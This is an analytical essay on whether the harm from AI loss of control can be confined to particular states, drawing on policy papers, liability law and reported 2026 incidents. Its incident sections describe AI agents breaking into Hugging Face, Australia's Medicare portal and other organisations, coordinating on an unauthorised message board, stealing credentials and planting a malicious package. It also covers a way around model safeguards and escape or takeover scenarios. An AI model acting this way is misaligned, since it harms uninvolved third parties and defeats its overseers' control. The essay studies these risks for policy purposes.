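Many schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended, though. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this partly to the fact that defending them takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas the American executive can restrict AI companies on its own. So a state may fail to protect itself even when it could do so at reasonable cost. The harm would still be excludable, because the state could have protected itself from it.

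Defences also leave the source of the danger in place. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center says that shutting down a rogue AI agent would require tracing the damage to the agent, finding the hardware it runs on and the person responsible, and having some means of forcing the hardware off. He points out that the hardware might be in a foreign data centre where the United States has no practical enforcement power. Without the host country's help, the United States would have to keep its defences up for as long as the agent kept running.

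### When no defence holds

Self-protection fails against an AI system that can defeat any one state's defences. The Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked AI developers in November 2026, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" Backup generators will get a hospital through a blackout, for example, but they won't help if an AI system can take over the generators too.

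Adaptation also takes time, and a society must survive its failures to learn from them. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and checks whether it worked. Societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some of the damage could be permanent.

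Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the premise that defenders will face an opponent that far outclasses them, because they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, along with the pair's view that controlling AI is enough without aligning it. Narayanan and Kapoor's own update makes the premise somewhat harder to dismiss, at least for cybersecurity, where they now consider it plausible that AI will upset the balance between attackers and defenders. They also think control can keep up with more capable agents only if people invest enough in it.

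There is also a wide range of possible systems between an ordinary computer worm and one that could beat every army in the world. A system in that range could overwhelm a poorly defended state but not a well-defended one. The harm would then be excludable only for a few rich governments. Those governments are also likely to have the most influence over how AI companies behave, and they would have the least reason to use it.

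### Unequal losses and private gains

Even if every state suffered, some would suffer more than others, depending on how much they rely on the failing system and how close they are to the company that built it. Founding Fuel's *How Rogue AI Agents Could Blindside India* (2026) raises the concern that India is putting AI agents to work faster than it is learning to govern them. A country that runs its banks and hospitals on such agents has more to lose from a widespread failure than one that still uses paper. Being close to the developer could help or hurt. The developer's own government may hear of the problem first and be able to intervene, but that country's networks may also be the first that a runaway system reaches. These differences don't make the harm excludable. A country could reduce its exposure by using less AI, but it would give up the benefits too, and that is unlikely to seem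 reasonable for long.

A state can also have reason to take a risk even when it cannot escape the harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares competition over AI to the nuclear arms race, in which taking part may have served each country's short-term interests but left humanity worse off. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that a state expecting to win the race may prefer it to cooperation, because the winner captures enormous gains that it would otherwise have to share or limit.

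In the earlier example, three states would lose 1,500, 800 and 200 in a catastrophe. Suppose the large state can rush an AI project, which makes the catastrophe one percentage point more likely but gives that state an advantage worth 18.

| | Expected harm | Private gain | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large state | 15 | 18 | +3 |
| Middle state | 8 | 0 | −8 |
| Small state | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| All three | 25 | 18 | −7 |

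The large state goes ahead, although the three states together lose 7 and it bears more of the expected harm than the other two combined. The benefit, unlike the harm, is excludable. A military lead or a dominant market position is valuable largely because other states don't have it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* can therefore call the risk non-excludable and still expect some states to find the race attractive.

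It also objects that nobody knows in advance who will win, and concludes that all states prefer coordinated restraint to a race with "uncertain winners and certain risks". That doesn't quite follow, because a large enough prize can be worth the gamble even though uncertainty reduces its value. If the large state had an even chance of winning, the advantage would have to be worth more than 30 instead of more than 15, and people who expect AI to bring world dominance would surely value it above 30.

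A worse catastrophe should make the large state more careful, and in the example it would hold back if it stood to lose more than 1,800. Roussel and colleagues describe a case in which the leading state pauses for a similar reason, even though it would probably win. They also describe one in which both states race towards likely ruin because each fears the other will win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the size of a shared catastrophe has no deterrent effect.

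Private gain can also tempt a state when the harm is local. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government could in theory tolerate accidents at home to help its AI industry win abroad. In 2025 they saw no sign of this, because the United States and China were competing to develop models and neither was rushing to use them carelessly. That is much less reassuring now that they accept that developing and evaluating AI is dangerous, as well as using it.

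If states take the risk for the prize, an agreement could limit how much of the prize a state keeps instead of reducing the danger. If the large state had to share half of its prize of 18 with the others, it would keep 9, less than its own expected harm of 15, and would have no reason to rush.

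## The case that AI safety is several goods, some of which can be withheld

An agreement to share the prize treats the benefits of AI separately from its dangers. AI Impacts made the same separation in 2016, when it divided "friendly AI" into parts and placed each in Scott Barrett's classification of global public goods. On this view, whether AI safety is a public good has no single answer, because some things people call AI safety are much easier to withhold than others.

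One part of AI safety is the technical work of giving a superintelligent system the right values and keeping control of it. AI Impacts classed this as a best-shot good, like deflecting an asteroid, because one country could do it for all. It expected some government to make a serious attempt alone, as long as governments weren't racing each other.

The political part is harder. A government that controlled superintelligence might keep the benefits for its own country or its political allies, by giving the system values that favour them or by telling it what to do. AI Impacts classed protection against this as mutual restraint, because every government able to build such a system would have to refrain from capturing the benefits. If governments expect the winner to keep everything, they are likely to race and neglect the technical work. AI Impacts therefore hoped for a taboo like the one against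 using nuclear weapons, perhaps with a treaty requiring safety measures and a fair division of the benefits.

Friendly AI as a whole is a global public good partly by definition, since AI that people don't use to benefit humanity doesn't count as friendly. A superintelligent system that obeyed one government perfectly would pose no danger of a loss of control, yet that government could deny its inventions to everybody else. The benefits of safe AI are public only if somebody decides to share them, but it is much harder to keep others from benefiting when a catastrophe is avoided.

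### Core goods and tools

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to separate these goods. Its sixteen contributors, who don't all agree with every point, come from institutions including Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Tsinghua University. The paper compares four statements from 2024 that use the term "global public good" in relation to AI, and finds that each applies it to something different.

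On the paper's reading, the Venice scientists meant safety protocols and ways to verify them. The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed at the UN General Assembly, is about scientific knowledge of AI. A Chinese report released in Shanghai concerns the ability to govern AI, and the UN's advisory body on AI included even the infrastructure that poorer countries need to develop it. People at a workshop on the draft paper suggested three more candidates, including human agency, or people's ability to make meaningful choices.

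Blomquist and colleagues sort these into three layers:

- The technical layer consists of safe and reliable AI systems, along with the tools for testing them. People have to build and maintain these, whereas clean air exists without anyone's help.
- The knowledge layer is the scientific understanding of AI and how to govern it. It becomes more valuable as more people contribute, but the expertise to use it is concentrated in a few institutions and regions.
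- The institutional layer includes rules for companies and plans for responding to incidents. One country can copy another's plan without making it less effective, but it may not have the trained staff to carry it out.

Blomquist and colleagues also distinguish the core good from the tools that help provide it. In public health, the core good is freedom from pandemics, and a vaccine is one of the tools. A country can hoard vaccines, but diseases still cross borders. They think AI is similar. States may keep safety tools to themselves for a technological advantage, but this "does not necessarily" make the core good excludable.

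Their caution is sensible, because their argument for the core good isn't very strong. They write that safety measures "naturally extend their protective benefits" beyond the country that created them. Their example is interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside an AI model, which companies may restrict for a while but which eventually influences the whole field. This is a reason to think that knowledge spreads despite restrictions, but it doesn't show that a country is protected from accidents elsewhere. In a table, they support the claim of non-excludability by noting that technical standards "can be shared globally", but so can films, which are still excludable because cinemas can turn people away.

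The distinction between the core good and the tools is still useful for answering a question that Blomquist and colleagues leave open: can the benefits of a safety measure be excludable, through patents and trade secrets, while the consequences of its failure are not? The answer is surely yes. Suppose a company discovers how to tell when its AI is lying and keeps the method secret. Its competitors can't use the method, but if a competitor's AI then deceives its makers and escapes, the company has no special protection from it.

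### Safety methods that make AI more capable

Blomquist and colleagues describe a further reason for states to withhold safety methods, which they call the "safety-capability paradox". Safety measures often require capable AI to work, and safety research often makes AI more capable. For example, training AI to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also more useful to an army. A government might be willing to share the safety benefit with a rival, but it can't do so without sharing the military benefit too.

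Sometimes it can. Blomquist and colleagues think that plans for responding to incidents, tools that detect harmful content, shutdown mechanisms and access controls are clearly separable from work on capabilities. They consider alignment research, improvements in reliability and scalable oversight much harder to separate. (Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check themselves.)

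The boundary is unclear even within their paper. They use interpretability as an example of research that could enable riskier applications, but later list interpretability tools among the work that can be "credibly separated" from capabilities. They put evaluations on either side, depending on whether running them requires sophisticated AI. A government deciding what to share would therefore have to examine each method, and its experts might disagree. People also have an incentive to mislabel research. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "safety-washing", the practice of describing advances in capabilities as advances in safety.

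They suggest that states could share sensitive methods through trusted intermediaries, or disclose the principle of a method while protecting the technical details. Countries with advanced AI and no major rivals could also take the lead in sharing, though the countries with the most advanced AI are currently rivals.

### Who can be denied research, tests and chips

Published alignment research comes closest to a pure public good. Nobody can stop a foreign laboratory from reading a paper that is freely available online. But using the research takes computing power, money and specialists, and Blomquist and colleagues point out that these inputs to safety work are both rival and excludable. Most countries don't build advanced AI, so they have little to apply the research to. They benefit when developers abroad use it to prevent accidents, even if nobody in those countries has read it.

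A company can withhold unpublished methods from everyone else, at least for a time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, credits "new training techniques" with making the model refuse 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. *Path to Astra* does not describe the techniques.

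OpenAI was a little more open about how it got Astra to stay within its authorised scope, mentioning changes early in training and more consistent grading later. After its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI set traps in a simulation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. A competitor can learn from this that consistent grading might help, but would still have to work out how to make grading consistent.

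Companies like Hugging Face don't have OpenAI's methods either, but they benefit if OpenAI's agents stop breaking into their computers. OpenAI could not easily withhold that benefit from particular companies. The results come from OpenAI's own simulations, though, and a model might behave differently outside them.

An outsider may know how to run an evaluation but be unable to do so, because the developer controls access to the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the American government and the UK's AI Security Institute among those who tested Claude Fable 5's safeguards before release. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic then promised the American government earlier access to important new models, help from its staff, and quick notice of serious ways around the safeguards. A government without such an arrangement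 may have to wait for the release and rely on what others choose to tell it.

Some secrecy about tests is useful because a public test loses its value if an AI model has already seen the answers. OpenAI was worried enough about this to build a private test from 20 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Test questions are partly rival because one developer can spoil them for everyone by letting a model train on them.

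Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, is an ordinary private good. A chip running one company's safety tests can't run another's at the same time, and governments can restrict chip exports. Blomquist and colleagues worried that American restrictions announced in January 2025 might divide the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots". Anthropic has promised the American government a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research, and other governments would presumably want one too. But a state also needs compute to build dangerous AI, so withholding it may make other countries safer.

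### Access to models that find security flaws

The best recent evidence that some safety goods can be withheld comes from models that are unusually good at finding software flaws. A hospital can use such a model to repair its systems, but a criminal can use it to break in, so developers have given access only to organisations they trust. This restriction makes the models club goods.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) names Microsoft, Nvidia and Google among them. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members from more than 15 countries. Many supplied widely used software or operated power, water and healthcare systems, and Anthropic estimated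 that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic did not name the countries. Business Today (2026), citing the Financial Times, listed eight European countries, including France and Germany, along with Canada, India, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. The list, which may be incomplete, does not include China or any country in Africa or Latin America. The Financial Times also reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access.

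The American government soon showed that it could take access away. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of Glasswing members. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including other companies' models, could find the same flaws.

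Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both versions for everyone, including Americans. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ENISA lost access, while two American companies, Dragos and Cisco, kept the older Preview model. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) describes allies whose cyber capabilities were "stunted by the loss".

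On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The list covered more than 100 American companies and institutions (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). The government lifted the controls four days later. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide, but foreign members of Glasswing had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed their access with the government.

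Excluding particular users soon became much easier. On 12 June Anthropic could exclude foreigners only by excluding everyone, but by October it had a system for checking who its customers were. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires companies to give their registration details and individuals to show government photo identification. The highest of its three access levels offers the least restricted version for testing systems such as power grids and interbank payment networks, and Anthropic reviews every application for that level together with the American government. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest model in the series, is also available only to organisations the company has vetted.

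The restrictions greatly change what a customer can do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each.

| Level of access | Attempts that the safeguards blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access (for most security teams) | 46 of 50 | 4 |
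| Red Team Access (for approved simulated attacks) | 0 of 50 | 34 |

These are attacks, so the low score for ordinary defenders is partly intentional. The test doesn't measure how much worse a country's defences become without the model, and it provides little evidence about attackers who try to get around the safeguards.

OpenAI has adopted a similar policy. In May 2026 it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved defenders of critical infrastructure. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning roughly that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to let a small, unnamed group of testers use these abilities first, then widen access through a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue. Other users get a version with stricter safeguards.

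Exclusion from one company's model may not last long, though. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) had already reported that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. A head start of some months could still help if defenders use it to repair their systems before attackers catch up.

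An organisation can also get the protection without access to the model. Anthropic lets approved security firms use Claude on behalf of customers who never have access to it. Just Security expects many organisations to move to cloud services run by the few companies with privileged access. Those organisations would be safer but would depend on suppliers whose own access a government could withdraw.

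### What withholding a tool does to the harm

A tool can protect people by preventing a loss of control or by limiting the damage in a particular place. Withholding it has very different effects in the two cases.

The first good to consider is prevention, illustrated here with invented numbers. The large state and the middle state from the earlier example each run an AI project with a 10 per cent chance of a loss of control. The large state discovers a method that cuts this chance to 2 per cent. In this example, nobody could escape the harm, and one project's failure does not make the other's more likely.

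| Who uses the method | Chance that at least one project fails |
|---|---|
| Neither state | 19.0% |
| The large state alone | 11.8% |
| Both states | 4.0% |

If the large state keeps the method secret, its own risk is 11.8 per cent, almost three times what it would be if both states used the method. Although the state can withhold the method, the harm remains non-excludable, and secrecy makes it more likely for everyone.

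The large state may still prefer secrecy. With 1,500 at stake, it would gain about 118 from sharing the method. If secrecy gives it an advantage worth 150, it will keep the method to itself, even though sharing would be worth 196 to the three states together. The other two could offer to pay for the method, since they would gain about 78 from it and the large state would need only 32 to make up the difference.

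Such a deal is harder to reach when a safety method also increases capability. Suppose the method also lets the middle state build more powerful and dangerous AI, so that its chance of failure falls only from 10 to 9 per cent. Sharing is then worth about 15 to the large state instead of 118. If the method raises the middle state's risk, sharing makes everyone less safe, and secrecy is better for all three.

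Tools that limit damage are different, because withholding them could help make the harm excludable. If a misaligned AI agent spreads by breaking into computers but can't beat well-patched systems, a country with access to Mythos might keep it out while a country without access could not. This case best supports the view that states can escape the harm.

Even here the benefits spill over, because countries use much of the same software. Help Net Security reports that Glasswing members found at least 129,000 flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026, and that Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software between April and October. Anyone can install repairs to open-source software, and fixing the flaws in members' systems should also help many outsiders, since many members make software that other organisations rely on. A company can therefore withhold the model and still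 share much of what it finds. Anthropic says the main bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing flaws, not finding them, so a country with access to the model but too few engineers may gain less than it hopes.

Another argument for keeping these models from most people is that fewer users may mean fewer chances for a model to take unauthorised actions. OpenAI lists such actions as a danger alongside malicious users, and a model that can break into well-protected systems would be hard to contain if it escaped. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's own evaluation, so limits on customers would not have stopped them.

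An escaped agent could use poorly defended computers in countries without access to attack the better-defended countries that have it. So even a government that would never let a rival use Mythos has a selfish reason to send that rival the repairs.

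## How far the harm from loss of control would spread

Writers who argue that no state could escape the harm mostly have in mind an AI system that could defeat any government, while those who argue that states could escape it are mostly thinking of something closer to a computer worm. They still disagree about which kind of event is likely and how far the damage would spread in intermediate cases.

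### Three degrees of lost control

*The Loss of Control Playbook: Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) sorts loss-of-control events by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard the event is to stop, which includes preventing the AI system from doing further damage and halting any process it has already started. Persistence does not include the difficulty of repairing damage already done.

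Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of losing control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They use that cost to measure both severity and persistence, because an event that hurts more people or lasts longer usually costs more. A cost of D dollars gets a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log(D) / log(550 trillion).

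A score of 100 stands for human extinction, and each tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points. The least costly of the 12 scenarios scores 71, with a cost of about $30 billion.

The mildest degree is *deviation*, an event that costs less than about $1.4 billion and is easy to stop. The threshold comes from the US Department of Homeland Security, which in 2011 treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. Their examples include a coding system that deleted a database despite instructions to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. A distant state would hardly notice such events. Stix and colleagues don't think deviations should be called loss of control, though they warn that some may be early signs of something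 worse.

*Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios are of this kind: two failures of critical infrastructure, two engineered pandemics, a war, a cyber incident, an economic disruption and a case of manipulating people. Whether a distant state could avoid the harm depends on the scenario. Stix and colleagues give the example of an AI system that escalates a conflict until countries bomb each other, and expect that people could in most cases contain the consequences or at least keep them within a region. A country on the other side of the world might lose trade without having its cities destroyed. A blackout would likewise stop at the edge of the power grid. A pandemic would probably reach everyone, although a rich island might delay it by closing its borders.

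How much harm a country suffers can depend more on the technology it shares with others than on its distance from them. In a scenario that Stix and colleagues take from Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. A distant country that had bought the same systems would lose much more than one that used different ones, and some countries could choose different systems in advance.

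*Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, and the four remaining scenarios all end in human extinction. Stix and colleagues point out that strict loss of control would affect all nations even if it began in only one, and infer that nations have a self-interest in preventing it abroad. By definition, no state could escape it, but Stix and colleagues deliberately do not estimate how likely it is.

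Their scale also measures only the total cost, not who bears it. In the earlier example, a catastrophe cost three states 1,500, 800 and 200. It would get the same score if the large state lost all 2,500 and the others nothing, but then only the large state would have a reason of its own to prevent it. A scale in dollars also gives little weight to poor countries. When a scenario's location was unclear, Stix and colleagues assumed it was the United States, so their estimates can't show how losses would vary between countries.

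Using one number for both severity and persistence also means the scale can't represent harm that is very persistent but not very severe. A program might, for example, copy itself from country to country for years without doing much damage anywhere. Persistence is probably the more important criterion for a distant state, because an event that nobody can stop has time to reach it, while one that ends in an afternoon does most of its damage near where it began.

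An event could also cascade from one degree of loss of control to the next. Stix and colleagues add that people may not be able to tell when they lost control. A distant government may therefore not know that a failure is bounded until it is over.

### Who bore the harm in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into the computers of outside organisations, mostly while the companies were testing the agents. Nobody has reported losses anywhere near $1.4 billion, so by Apollo's measure these were all deviations. They are still evidence of who gets hurt when agents go beyond what their developers intended.

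| Developer | Victim | Victim's country | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | United States | Access to internal data, credentials and five datasets of test solutions |
| OpenAI | Holders of four accounts on other online services | Not disclosed | Agents used two accounts to relay or store data, and only read from the other two |
| OpenAI | Services Australia, which runs Medicare | Australia | Access to aggregate statistics, file names and parts of internal program files |
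| Anthropic | Unnamed company | Not disclosed | Access to credentials and several hundred rows of data |
| Anthropic | Unnamed security company | Not disclosed | Theft of credentials, and access to more of its systems |
| Anthropic | Third unnamed organisation | Not disclosed | Unauthorised access, which the model ended itself |

The deepest intrusion was at Hugging Face in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating for several days on an unauthorised message board. Thubron reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* that the agents gained administrator access to several internal systems and could change part of the company's source code.

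With that much access, they might have done harm far beyond the company. People download AI models and software from Hugging Face, so tampering with a popular one could have affected users in many countries. But Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered any public models, datasets or software. The only customer content they reached was five datasets with solutions to hacking challenges. The company's first alert had sounded more serious. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that the alert warned that the breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials.

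Some harm did reach people outside the test. The agents used four accounts on four other services, including one belonging to a customer of the computing company Modal Labs. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* (2026) adds that OpenAI found no evidence of a broader impact on those services or their other users. The account holders were affected only because their accounts were useful to the agents. They had no part in the test and no connection to Hugging Face's data.

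The Australian case is the clearest example of effects crossing a national border. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, because the portal blocked access to some of the Australian figures it was looking for. Australia had no role in building or testing the agent. A country's exposure to failures abroad may therefore depend on what its computers contain, as well as on how much AI it uses.

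The direct harm was slight. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calling the impact "relatively minor", and OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. By comparison, a 2024 cyberattack on the Australian prescription service MediSecure exposed the personal and health information of around 12.9 million people and eventually forced the company into administration, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Investigating the OpenAI incident probably cost Australia more than the damage did, since the government set up a taskforce and began both a review and a forensic inquiry.

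Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,006 test sessions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) describes the worst, in which Claude Opus 4.7 confused a real company with a fictional target of the same name and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour, including a security company's scanner that routinely tests new packages. The model then stole that company's credentials and used them to gain further access.

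Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations* notes that Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders can't tell whether these effects also crossed a border. In the third case, an internal research model stopped once it identified the system it had reached as real.

In the 2026 incidents, effects spread beyond the developer's own systems to organisations, and at least one foreign government, that had nothing to do with the test. The harm was small and stayed largely with the organisations whose computers the agents had entered. Nothing suggests that it spread to the rest of their countries' networks.

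### Finding out too late

Several victims could not protect themselves because they did not know what had happened. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that two of the three victims were unaware of the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them, and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. The earliest cases dated from April, and Anthropic sent its notifications on 27 July.

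*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives a timeline based on documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not email Services Australia until 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach. It sent the message to an address for tips from the public, where it went unnoticed for about 36 hours. Another week passed before the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach.

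The delay did little damage this time. But if the agent had left something harmful behind, Australia would have had it on a government server for the whole southern winter, and only an American company could have given a warning.

Developers could choose whether to give a warning. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged this to the Australian parliament in October, and that they would welcome a legal duty to report. In November the government accepted a recommendation to create that duty. Such a law should help Australia, but a country without one would still depend on the developer's goodwill. It is therefore easier to keep a warning from a country than to keep the harm from it, much as it was with SARS.

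### What the small incidents cannot show

These cases don't show that states can keep out harm from AI. Harm can stay small because the victim's defences work, because the system isn't capable of more, or because it isn't trying to do more. Only working defences would be evidence that a state can protect itself, and defences did little to limit the harm here. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted to know why Australia's own systems had failed to detect the breach.

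The harm probably stayed small mainly because the agents were only trying to get test answers and health statistics, and access to a power grid would not have helped. Anthropic said that it found no evidence of a model "pursuing a goal of its own" in its three cases, and that most of the models wrongly believed they were still in a simulation. A misaligned system that sought control over resources would have much less reason to stop at five datasets.

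Some of the victims could nevertheless have kept the agents out fairly easily. Anthropic's models got in by basic means such as weak passwords, which an organisation can fix in an afternoon. The Medicare portal was an old system, and the minister responsible has asked for its data to be moved to a newer, better-protected platform. Hugging Face would have found it harder to keep the agents out, because OpenAI's agents also exploited previously unknown flaws. So the harm from present systems looks partly excludable, but protection gets harder as the attacker gets better.

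A far more capable system could break this pattern in ways that the incidents cannot be used to test. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype that had attacked Hugging Face. If a system had copied itself onto computers in several countries, the developer might no longer have that option, and neither would the governments that depended on it. The system could also learn from failed attempts and change its methods, so a defence that worked one month might not work the next.

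Most of these cases came to light because developers searched their own records, so the sample would also miss a system that was good at hiding. Much of what is known about the harm comes from the developers and victims, who have some reason to play it down. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that the government had not released the full report on the Medicare breach when it announced its response on 10 November. The incidents are good evidence about careless agents with narrow aims, but very weak evidence for or against the argument that a system able to take over would harm everyone.

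### Wide but uneven damage

Ordinary malicious software better illustrates damage on a larger scale. NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in June 2017, spread on its own between computers. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Wired, 2018) cites a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in damage, which would score about 68 on Apollo's scale. The damage was very uneven. A Ukrainian official estimated that the software had wiped a tenth of all computers in the country. Abroad, it cost the American drugmaker Merck about $870 million, FedEx $400 million and the Danish shipping company Maersk $300 million, while many other firms lost nothing. It also spread back to Russia and hit the state oil company Rosneft. Neither being far from Ukraine nor having made the weapon reliably protected a country. Preparation gave only partial protection, because a computer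 with the latest security update could still be infected by another on the same network that lacked it. Maersk was able to rebuild its network partly through luck, because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected the one computer that still held an intact copy of some essential data.

If a misaligned AI system spread this way, the damage might not stay so uneven for long. Unlike NotPetya, a capable AI system could look for a new way in when a company blocked the old one, and it could keep trying until it reached the places that escaped at first.

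### Whether victims abroad can recover their losses

Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that victims abroad can't count on the developer to pay for the harm, because liability law is mostly national and harm from AI often crosses borders. If that's right, a state that fails to keep the harm out may also be unable to shift the cost to the developer.

A foreign victim must first find a court that has jurisdiction and establish which country's law applies. Usually it is the law of the place where the harm occurred, but that place can be hard to determine when the developer, the computers and the victims are all in different countries. Tran gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead. Most cases of lost control would be considerably harder to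 pursue, because in the mayor's case both the victim and the harm were easy to identify.

It may also be unclear whom to sue. Suppose a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on a free American model, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice. The local company is probably liable, but Tran considers the American developer's responsibility legally unsettled. Proving that an opaque system caused a particular injury is difficult even within one country. The European Union has made this somewhat easier with a revised directive on defective products, but it never adopted a separate directive on AI liability. Such reforms do little for victims outside the country or bloc that adopts them.

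Some countries would recover more of their losses than others, so two that suffered the same damage could bear very different shares of the cost. Tran points to large differences in the quality of courts and in how well insurance markets work. A victim in a rich country may be able to claim on a policy and leave the insurer to pursue the developer, while a victim in a poor country bears the loss alone.

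The public knows of no compensation for the Medicare breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australian police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. These facts concern punishment rather than damages, and there was little damage to claim for. But they suggest that even a wealthy government that knows who was responsible may not make a claim, and a victim who never learns of a breach can't make one.

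Better compensation would affect prevention as well as fairness. In the earlier example, a large state rushes an AI project worth 18 to it, which adds 15 to its own expected harm and 10 to that of the other two states together. If the others could recover a share r of their losses from the large state, its total cost would be

15 + 10r.

This exceeds 18 once r is above 0.3, so the rushed project becomes a bad deal if the other states can recover just over 30 per cent of their losses. Even a quite incomplete system of liability could therefore change what a government or company decides to do.

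However, it works only if somebody can pay. Tran distinguishes harms by how complex they are and how quickly people must respond. Simple harms with identifiable victims are the easiest to insure, and insurers have begun testing policies for losses caused by chatbot errors. The harms to the companies that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into would mostly be of this kind. Nuclear accidents are already too expensive for private insurers alone, so governments often cover the rest. A catastrophe caused by AI could cost more than any single state can afford. In the example, the other two states would claim up to 1,000 from a state that had just lost 1,500 itself. After a strict loss of control, nobody would be left to claim or to pay.

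States could pay into a common fund beforehand, which would at least cover bounded failures too costly for a single developer to cover. Tran considers this kind of scheme but sees substantial political barriers while states treat AI as an arms race. It is also unclear why taxpayers should insure private companies against the risks of their own products, particularly taxpayers in countries that have no such companies.

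## Whether safety depends on the least careful, the best or all developers

A state that can neither keep out the harm nor recover its losses must rely on prevention, much of which happens in other countries' laboratories. Its best policy then depends on how the efforts of different developers combine. If the least careful developer determines everyone's safety, a careful state gains little by perfecting its own precautions and should focus on the careless project abroad. If one excellent developer can protect everybody, the state should back that developer instead.

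### Risks that multiply

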